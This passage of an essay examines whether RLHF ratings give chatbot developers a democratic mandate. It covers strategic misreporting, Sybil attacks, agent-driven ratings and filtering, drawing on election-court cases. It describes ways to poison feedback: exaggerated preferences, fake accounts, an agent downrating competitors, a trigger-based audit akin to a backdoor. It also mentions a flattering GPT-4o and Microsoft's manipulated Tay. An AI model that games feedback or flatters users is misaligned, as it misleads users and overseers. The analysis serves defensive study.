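A single liar can do far more harm than this. In another of the researchers' examples, every rater but one mildly prefers answer A, and these preferences add up to a large benefit. The remaining rater gains slightly from B but claims to care intensely about a feature of B that matters to nobody. The method counts this claim as real and picks B, so almost all of the benefit is lost. The damage is limited only by the maximum strength of preference that raters can report. The researchers constructed this example as a worst case, and it doesn't show how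 much harm a typical liar would do.

A rule that helps the least satisfied can be even easier to exploit. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raters divide 100 percent between two answers. One rater gives the first answer 60 percent and the second 40, and everyone else gives them 20 and 80. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20 and 40, and scales these up to 33 and 67 percent. If the lone rater instead reports about 87 and 13, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, which scale to 60 and 40, the split that rater wanted. This works against any number of honest opponents.

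Park and colleagues suggest imposing costs on raters, set so that each rater does best by telling the truth. An employer could perhaps do this with hired annotators by adjusting their pay. Ordinary users seem unlikely to pay to press a thumbs-down button, and if they did, rich users would find it easier to take part.

Without payments, guaranteeing honesty can lead to much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, and a later version that covers rules using chance, to prove that any strategyproof method can do up to k times worse than the best possible result, where k is the number of raters. Such a method may have to follow one rater, whose favourite answer might be the one everybody else likes least. With 100 raters, that answer could give the group one percent of the satisfaction that another answer would have given.

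They then offer a compromise, a method that estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer, such as its length or caution, and takes the median for each feature separately. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that a rater who lies can still gain, but only up to a bound that shrinks as raters supply more comparisons. To halve the bound, each rater has to supply four times as many comparisons.

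The method assumes that the model can change each feature independently of the others. For example, a chatbot would need to be able to become more cautious without becoming wordier, which real models often can't do. The method also requires many comparisons from each rater. One term in the bound on lost performance is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The true loss may be smaller than the bound, but the guarantee suits a small panel of diligent raters much better than millions of users who occasionally press a button.

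Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two simpler rules. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One rule holds a separate vote on each question the model may face and ignores how strongly people feel, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The other, called random dictatorship, picks one rater at random and does what that person wants. A single model can implement this rule without an actual draw by varying its answers in the right proportions. If 300 of 400 raters want the milk warning, it appears in about three quarters of the answers. Both rules are strategyproof and give people what they want when everyone agrees.

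Each rule has a drawback. Voting question by question ignores how strongly people care, so a student who badly needs to hear about a college grant is outvoted by the larger number who would mildly prefer not to. Random dictatorship gives each group of users influence in proportion to its size, including the one user in fifty who would like instructions for a weapon. A developer would surely exclude such answers, but it would then be deciding for itself which of its users' wishes count.

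Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, amounts to random dictatorship in an idealized case where people's choices contain no noise and each person's share of the labels is the same on every question. A campaign breaks the second condition, because its members supply a large share of the labels on one subject and few on anything else. Random dictatorship would also give someone with five hundred accounts five hundred chances of being chosen as the dictator.

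### One person, one account

All of these rules depend on knowing who the raters are. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why this is hard in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave the attack its name. He considered a computer network with no central authority to vouch for its members. Members see only each other's messages, so they can't tell directly whether two names belong to two people or one.

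A system without a central authority can set a test that takes resources, such as a hard calculation. But someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. The tests must also be simultaneous, or one computer can take the test for one name after another without limit. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since an attacker with enough false names can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate.

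A chatbot developer can act as a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't make the problem insoluble for it. But the result does mean that someone has to check identities and everyone else has to trust whoever does it. The usual checks, such as a phone number or payment card, mostly make fake accounts more expensive, as logins do on Chatbot Arena. A raw-milk association that wanted to buy a few hundred votes might still be able to afford them.

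Proof of personhood, a more ambitious idea, aims to show that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, and his colleagues have proposed gatherings called pseudonym parties, which take place in many towns at the same moment. Each person who attends gets one digital token without having to give a name, and nobody can attend two gatherings because they happen simultaneously. This meets Douceur's requirement that tests be simultaneous, but people would have to travel to a gathering before they could give feedback on a chatbot.

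World, which Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb to check that no one enrolls twice. This is far more practical than a worldwide party, but much worse for privacy if something goes wrong, because people can't replace an iris as they can a stolen password. Kenya's government suspended the project in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024. If OpenAI, which Altman runs, used World to count its users' votes, he would have a hand in both counting the votes and deciding what to do about them.

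Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a credential that a government or other issuer gives to each person only once. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees the same made-up name each time the person returns, so it can count them only once, but it can't link that name to their accounts elsewhere.

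The issuer still has to check each person at the start, usually with documents or a biometric scan. People who lack documents, distrust their government or don't want to make the effort will drop out. A user in a country that punishes dissent may reasonably doubt that their rating of an answer about its rulers will stay anonymous. Counting only verified people would therefore give a developer better evidence that the raters are distinct people, but worse evidence that they represent everyone affected. Holders can also sell or lend their credentials, so the person giving the ratings may not be the one the issuer checked.

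AI agents create the same gap on a larger scale. They carry out tasks on a person's behalf, often while logged in to that person's accounts. A credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but not who or what submitted the feedback. Tests that ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights do little to stop software that can interpret images, and the agent may have its owner's permission to use the account anyway.

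Suppose 200,000 people use the same shopping agent, and its maker has set it to mark down any chatbot answer that recommends a competitor. An identity check would find nothing wrong, because each rating comes from the account of a different, verified person, even though one company decided them all. In the net neutrality fraud, companies attached real people's names to comments without asking, whereas the agent's maker might have obtained permission in the terms of service.

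Other uses of agents are harder to object to. A blind user might tell an agent to mark down every answer that a screen reader can't handle, and the agent's ratings would then express what that person wants, perhaps more reliably than occasional clicks. The developer sees the same kind of click in both cases. It could require a new fingerprint or face scan with each rating, which would keep most agents out. But one of the best arguments for counting ratings was that they are quick and easy to give, and few people would scan their face to make a minor complaint about an answer.

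### Dissent and trolling

An identity check can't detect whether a real person is trolling, so a developer worried about insincere ratings has to go back to filters. Filters can be circular, which is a deeper problem than wastefulness.

Suppose most early raters like the milk warning, and the developer trains a model on their ratings, then deletes the ratings of users who often disagree with its predictions. This removes the ratings of the association's hired voters, but also those of people who sincerely find the warning tiresome. The next model, trained on the remaining ratings, predicts even more confidently that people like the warning, so the next dissenters stand out more. Eventually the developer can report near-unanimity among its users, based only on the ratings it kept. Ju and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied such repeated rounds and did not know whether errors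 would build up or correct themselves.

A recent method makes the circularity explicit. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value α, which training adjusts together with the scores R:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(A) − R(B))))

If a rater's choices agree with the current scores, α becomes positive and the rater gains influence. If the choices seem unrelated to the scores, α moves towards zero. If they consistently contradict the scores, α becomes negative and the method counts them in reverse. In tests on simulated robots, the method extracted useful information from saboteurs whose choices other methods would have discarded or taken at face value.

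Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when most raters are hostile. It estimates each rater's quality from the ranking it has learned so far, and early in training the larger side determines that ranking. If that side is hostile, the method treats its ratings as reliable and reverses the honest ones. In their synthetic tests, it chose the right side about 99 percent of the time when reliable raters were in the majority. Applied to the milk ratings after the campaign, where 350 people opposed the warning and 300 supported it, such a method could in principle reverse the 300 supporting ratings and turn a narrow split into near unanimity.

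A robot that opens drawers has a defined task, so a rater who always prefers the worse attempt is unhelpful. In SafetyMix, too, paid workers had decided which sentences were safe before the experiment began. Ratings of a chatbot's tone or politics have no such standard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says ordinary quality checks suit preference data badly, partly because annotators differ from one another and there is no correct label to compare them with.

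Cai and Li's filter is less obviously circular, because its standard comes from comparing two models and not from the ratings themselves. But someone still has to decide which model is stronger. Suppose OpenAI had paired answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and treated GPT-5 as the better model. Because the attentiveness score, η, can't go below zero, a #keep4o supporter who carefully chose GPT-4o's answer every time would have scored zero, the same as someone clicking at random.

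This may be tolerable for a developer that only wants a better product, since it has a view of what a good answer is and uses ratings that fit that view. But it can't present the result as its users' decision, because it has removed the users who disagreed. In Coyne's terms, the remaining raters are an extension of the designers' judgment.

### Judging conduct instead of opinions

A defender of the mandate claim can reply that a developer can filter ratings without looking at the opinions they express. The developer can delete ratings when one device controls fifty accounts, when somebody rates four answers a second around the clock, or when records show that a company paid for them. Such a test catches the student who sent 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and would also have caught him if he had opposed it. It doesn't remove ratings from sincere people who organize openly.

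This reply answers the charge of circularity because the developer can apply the test without knowing which side a rating supports, and dissenters don't have to change their minds to pass it. Election officials similarly remove duplicate names from the register without asking how those people vote.

A test can still favour one side even if it doesn't depend on raters' opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether raters are consistent with themselves. In one public dataset, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater scored two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, calling one as harmful as possible and the other completely harmless. Such raters may have no settled opinion for a developer to count, and deleting their ratings seems as neutral as a filter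 could be.

The filter still changed the results. The more consistent raters judged the prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer that adopted this filter would end up with a more cautious chatbot without having asked its users whether they wanted one.

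The inconsistent raters may have looked permissive only because they answered at random. Random answers average about 50, which would look permissive if most of the prompts were clearly harmful. Deleting those answers would then remove only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude any particular group. They call it an open question whether filtering this way produces a better reward model.

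Consistency is hard to test on a live chatbot because users choose their own prompts and rarely rate the same answer twice. Testing it also wouldn't stop a disciplined campaign, since a milk producer who marks down every warning is consistent, whether out of conviction or because the association asked. Tests of users' behavior are good at finding one person behind many accounts but poor at finding insincerity, because a real person clicks the same button whether or not the rating is sincere.

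Even a test of conduct leaves choices to the developer. Fifty accounts on one device may belong to a troll or to the readers at a public library. When the developer limits the number of accounts per device, it decides how many library users to exclude for each troll it catches. It could also search for fake accounts only when ratings go against a change it wants. The total would then be biased even if every deletion were justified.

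This danger is smaller in elections because officials set the rules before anyone votes, apply them to every district, and answer to a court when they remove a voter. A developer could copy most of that. It could publish its tests in advance, run them on feedback about every subject, report what each result would have been without them, and let people object when it discards their ratings. Someone outside the company would also need to check that it had done so, since outsiders can't otherwise see the ratings.

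## Does manipulation void the claim or only particular results?

Elections survive some fraud and a great deal of error. If a single false ballot cancelled a mandate, no government of a large country would have one. So when somebody argues that fake accounts and organized campaigns defeat the mandate claim, it matters which of three things they mean:

- The result thesis: a manipulated result carries no mandate.
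- The channel thesis: a channel that people could manipulate without anyone noticing never carries a mandate, even if nobody has manipulated it.
- The kind thesis: manipulation shows that aggregates are not the kind of thing that could carry a mandate.

To accept the result thesis, a developer would only have to throw out the affected ratings and keep the rest. The channel thesis would rule out today's rating buttons altogether, and the kind thesis would also rule out any improved version.

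### Twenty-six votes in Etobicoke Centre

Courts have long had to decide when a flawed election still counts. In the May 2011 Canadian federal election, Ted Opitz beat Borys Wrzesnewskyj by 26 of the 52,794 votes cast in Etobicoke Centre, a Toronto district, according to I-CONnect's *Canadian Election Administration Goes to Court*. Wrzesnewskyj asked a court to annul the result because of irregularities, though he didn't allege fraud. An Ontario judge set aside 79 votes, mostly over faulty or missing paperwork, and annulled the election because that number exceeded Opitz's margin of victory.

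In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Opitz v. Wrzesnewskyj* (2012), four of the seven judges reversed that decision. They held that an official's mistake doesn't invalidate a vote if the voter was entitled to cast it. At two polling stations, 41 registration certificates were missing, but there was evidence that officials had completed and later mislaid them. At another, ten certificates had the official's signature but not the voter's. The majority restored at least 59 votes, which left 20 in doubt, fewer than the 26 needed to annul the election. The three dissenting judges would have annulled it because they thought registration and identification were part of being entitled to vote, so nobody could supply them afterwards.

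Both sides applied what Canadian courts call the "magic number" test, under which an election is annulled if the invalid votes equal or exceed the winner's margin. The test assumes that every invalid vote went to the winner. The majority thought this highly improbable, but ballots are secret, and nobody had offered the court a more realistic method that was reliable and preserved that secrecy.

Other countries use similar rules. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* in 2025. The report's central criterion is whether irregularities may have affected the outcome. Some countries, such as Norway, require this to be more likely than not, while others, such as Estonia, require only that it be possible. The commission wants genuine and objective doubt about the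 result, but thinks requiring proof that the result changed would be too strict.

Courts set a high bar for annulling an election because annulment also does harm. The Canadian majority pointed out that it cancels the votes of everyone in the district and leaves the new election to a somewhat different set of voters with different information.

The test is easy to apply to ratings. Suppose 300 people prefer the answer that warns against raw milk, 100 prefer the one without the warning, and some of the 300 ratings look suspicious. If the developer removes 199 suspicious ratings, the answer with the warning still leads 101 to 100. If it removes 200, the two answers tie, and under the Canadian rule a tie is enough to void the result.

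A developer can improve on the magic number test because it can see how each suspicious account voted. Suppose it finds 250 suspicious accounts, of which 170 voted for the warning and 80 against. The test would void the result, since 250 is more than the margin of 200. But removing those votes from the count leaves the warning ahead by 130 to 20.

So the result thesis is too strong, and a better version is that a result carries no mandate if manipulation could have changed it. The raw-milk association's campaign turned a 300 to 100 lead for the warning into a 350 to 300 defeat. If its 250 votes had come from fake accounts, they would have been enough to change the result, since the new margin was only 50.

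Training complicates this because a model's behaviour depends on the size of a lead as well as on which answer is ahead. The table uses the earlier formula for the best compromise in training, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

| Suspicious ratings removed | Remaining split | Answers that include the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 to 100 | Over 99.9% |
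| 100 | 200 to 100 | 99.9% |
| 175 | 125 to 100 | 90% |
| 199 | 101 to 100 | 52% |
| 200 | 100 to 100 | 50% |

With 199 ratings removed, the same answer wins, but the chatbot leaves out the warning almost half the time. A candidate who wins an election by one vote gets the whole seat, but a model's behaviour can change by degrees, so a developer who applied the test from election law would have to say in advance how large a change counts as a different result.

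### What the test takes for granted

The Canadian judges could do their calculation because the election had produced everything they needed. Everyone knew the count, the voters had known they were choosing who should represent the district, and voting had ended on a fixed date. Officials had kept poll books and certificates that the judges could check station by station. The losing candidate had a reason to look for mistakes and a legal right to bring them to a court that could annul the result.

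| What the test needs | Training on user feedback today | Could a developer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A published count | Developers rarely publish ratings, let alone by subject | Yes |
| A known question | Raters judge single answers, and the developer infers the rest | Only by holding a separate vote on a stated change |
| A date | Ratings keep arriving, and old ones may stay in the data | Yes, by freezing the data on an announced day |
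| An audit | Only the developer has the records | Yes, if it lets outsiders in |
| Someone entitled to contest the result | Users can complain, but nobody has to answer | Only by giving up the last word |

Part of an audit would take little computing time. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents the method that found the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores to confirm that the order changes. This took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. The method can miss a fragile result, but it doesn't report a sturdy result as fragile. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much sturdier than Chatbot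 Arena. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes.

Such a figure shows how few votes would have been enough to change a result, while an election court counts votes that were improper. When the researchers applied their method to professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top-ranked team, but that is not evidence that the team had cheated.

Auditing a reward model takes more work because the model has far more parameters than a leaderboard has scores. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) adapts a similar technique to estimate how much each piece of feedback changed a reward model, and uses the estimates to detect biased raters. A developer could use this technique to find the ratings that most affected its chatbot's answers about milk.

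Outsiders have no such records. According to *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), users and outside auditors lack the technical means to check whether a company has trained on logged conversations about users' documents. The paper's remedy is for an auditor to put a trigger in some documents, give feedback that rewards an unusual style whenever the trigger appears, and later look for that style in the model. This is technically close to planting a backdoor, though a harmless one. Outsiders who need such a method just to learn what a model was trained on are poorly placed to dispute a feedback count.

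The right to contest a result would be the hardest for a developer to provide. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues that, in political settings, contestability requires institutional processes and clear authority to revise a model, as well as technical tools that explain its outputs. Ratings also have no losing candidate to challenge the result, and people who wanted the milk warning kept can't know they lost because they don't know there was a count. A developer could ask a food-safety group to argue their side and promise in advance to accept an outside panel's ruling. But at OpenAI, that would mean giving up the veto that Altman says he and the board hold.

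### Voting machines nobody could check

The channel thesis was tested in Germany, where some districts used voting computers that stored votes only electronically in the 2005 parliamentary election. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, had helped examine a nearly identical Dutch model and reported that a person with a little training could swap its memory in under five minutes. Germany's interior ministry replied that no election is absolutely secure, and that people can tamper with ballot boxes too.

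The ministry's reply is a good objection to the channel thesis in its simplest form. If the mere possibility of undetected fraud voided a mandate, paper elections wouldn't carry one either. But the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) saw an important difference in degree. Fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one change to a program can falsify every vote on one or many machines. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, and that using the machines had therefore been unconstitutional. A recount would not have helped, because it would only have read the same stored votes again.

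Yet the court let the election result stand. There was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them, the law had been unclear at the time, and voters had chosen the parliament in good faith. The interest in keeping that parliament in place outweighed an uncertain and probably marginal effect on the result.

Austria's constitutional court is stricter. If officials break a rule meant to prevent manipulation, the court treats the breach as capable of influencing the result, even without evidence of manipulation. In 2016 it annulled a presidential runoff after officials had given early results to selected media and mishandled the count of postal votes, although there was no evidence of intentional fraud.

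Neither court accepted the channel thesis in full. The German judges stopped the use of a channel that could not be checked, but they let its earlier results stand. The Austrian judges voided a result because officials had broken the channel's rules, although the channel otherwise worked.

A developer has a weaker claim to leniency than the German parliament had. Removing an elected parliament is drastic, whereas OpenAI returned most of its users to an older GPT-4o in about a day. In Canada, whoever challenges an election bears the burden of proof, which is reasonable when candidates' representatives can watch the voting. With ratings, the burden should fall on the developer, because it is the one asserting a mandate and the only one who can see the records. If it can't let anyone check them, nobody else has a reason to accept its claim, even if all its users happened to be real and sincere.

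The kind thesis remains, but it would also count against elections, which are aggregates that people can manipulate too. Even Dahl, who denied that an election endorses a president's policies, accepted that it confers the powers of the office.

A defender of the kind thesis might reply that people at least know what cheating in an election is. The Canadian majority could say that citizens who are 18 or older and live in the district are entitled to vote, and that each gets one ballot. With ratings, nobody has settled whether a person who rates forty answers about milk should count once or forty times, or whether a dairy's business account should count at all, so it is partly a matter of opinion which ratings are surplus.

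This is a real defect, but it would exist even without fake accounts, and a developer could fix it by writing the rules. If aggregate ratings can't give a developer a mandate, the reason must be something like the raters' ignorance of what they are deciding, and manipulation is not evidence of that.

### A test that ignores who won

People often call feedback "brigading" or "community feedback" depending on whether they like the result. If accusations of manipulation only express disappointment, no version of the three theses is worth much.

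Election courts also have to deal with suspected manipulation. On 6 December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, four days after it had confirmed the result. It cited newly declassified intelligence about undeclared campaign money and the hidden use of digital technology and AI to favour one candidate. The Venice Commission declined to judge the facts of that case, but it said that a court should state exactly which violations occurred and on what evidence, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It also said that a candidate's success on social media does not prove that the candidate broke a rule, and that the content of a campaign is rarely a ground for annulment because opponents regularly regard each other's policy claims as disinformation.

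A developer could use much the same test. It would have to publish its rules in advance, identify the accounts that broke them, give its evidence, and compare the number of invalid ratings with the winning margin. To keep reviewers from being influenced by which answer won, it could hide the answers and label them X and Y.

The test is useful only if it also applies to people with a good cause. Suppose 180 honest users vote against the milk warning and 150 vote for it. A children's health charity, afraid that families will get sick, sets up 60 fake accounts, and the warning wins 210 to 180. The 60 fake votes exceed the margin of 30, so the result carries no mandate. The same would be true if a dairy had bought the votes.

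Removing the fake votes doesn't oblige the developer to drop a warning that protects children, though the charity could claim otherwise. The developer can no longer justify the warning by saying that users asked for it, but it can keep the warning because raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, and say that this is the reason. The fact that the opposing votes were fake doesn't make the 180 honest votes a mandate either, since they may fail the other conditions.

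The charity might also say that the dairies cheat, so its own fake accounts only restore the balance. This might be true, but the charity can't know how many fake accounts the dairies have, and each side will tend to overestimate the other's. The developer is better placed to remove both sides' fake accounts.

An audit also protects people who haven't cheated, because anyone can dismiss a result as brigading if nobody can check the channel it came from. The German Federal Constitutional Court held that the public must be able to detect election fraud and to refute unjustified suspicion of it. When critics called #keep4o supporters fake accounts, the supporters had no way to prove them wrong.

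### Channel, rule and weight

A campaign can supply ratings, but the developer, not users, chooses the channel, the rule and the weight, and the weight alone can matter more than the votes. With the milk ratings at 300 to 100, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the share of answers that include the warning from nearly all to 75 percent.

Even so, a company can shift blame onto its raters. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", after the "agency laundering" that the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham describe. If raters provide evidence or have authority, the developer has some reason not to interfere with their judgments, so they take on part of the responsibility for the outcome. If they only extend the developer's own judgment, the developer keeps all the responsibility. A company misattributes responsibility when its public account of its training doesn't match how the training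 works. For example, it might say that the public decides while it screens out raters who disagree with its staff.

A developer that says "users asked for it" when announcing a warmer or more permissive model is open to this charge if it would have ignored the same users when they asked for something it didn't want to build. One way to check is to look for cases where the company followed its ratings against its own interest or judgment. OpenAI did the opposite when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, following its own judgment against its ratings.

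Manipulation gives a company a second way to shift blame. It can credit its users when a change is popular and blame an attack when the change goes wrong. In its statement about Tay, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but also said, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

Both parts of Microsoft's statement can be true. A burglar is guilty even if the warehouse owner left the door open, and the owner still has to answer to the people who stored their goods there. But Microsoft accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the misuse, which is narrower than responsibility for releasing a chatbot that would publish whatever strangers dictated, without review. Microsoft also said it couldn't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. That is reasonable up to a point, but the people Tay insulted had not agreed to be exposed to those mistakes.

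Coyne thinks there may be good reason to leave responsibility with developers, so that someone is always accountable for the harm a model causes. Manipulation strengthens that case, because users who rated honestly have done nothing wrong, the people behind fake accounts often can't be found, and only the developer could have checked the ratings before using them.

### Manipulated feedback as evidence

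If ratings carry no mandate, a developer can still use them as evidence, but only on some questions. Coyne thinks evidence is the wrong model when reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither the facts nor a community's standards settle the matter. A developer therefore can't justify changing a system's values on a contested political question by calling the ratings evidence instead of a mandate.

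Manipulation does the least damage to evidence that somebody can check. If fifty accounts report that a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a pharmacist can check the dose, even if one person runs all the accounts. False reports still waste the pharmacist's time and may crowd out true ones.

Evidence about what people want is more fragile, because it consists largely of the count. Even so, a one-sided campaign doesn't damage all of it equally. Suppose a developer wants to know whether most users like the milk warning, and that 60 percent of honest ratings will favour it if they do and 40 percent if they don't. A favourable honest rating is then 1.5 times as likely if most users like the warning as if they don't.

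Suppose half of all ratings come from fake accounts that always favour the warning. The chance that a given rating is favourable is then 80 percent if most users like the warning and 70 percent if they don't. A favourable rating is only 1.14 times as likely in the first case, so it is very weak evidence that most users like the warning. But an unfavourable rating can come only from an honest user. The chance of one is 20 percent if most users like the warning and 30 percent if they don't, so it is still 1.5 times as likely in the second case, as before. A developer that knows which way the fake ratings lean can therefore still learn from ratings that go the other way.

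The developer often won't know which side cheated or how much. If it's missing either fact, it has to discount favourable and unfavourable ratings alike, and at some point a few hundred clicks become less informative than a small survey. The developer also chooses whom to survey, so a campaign can't add responses by opening more accounts. To find out what users think of a milk warning, the developer could ask 400 of them at random.
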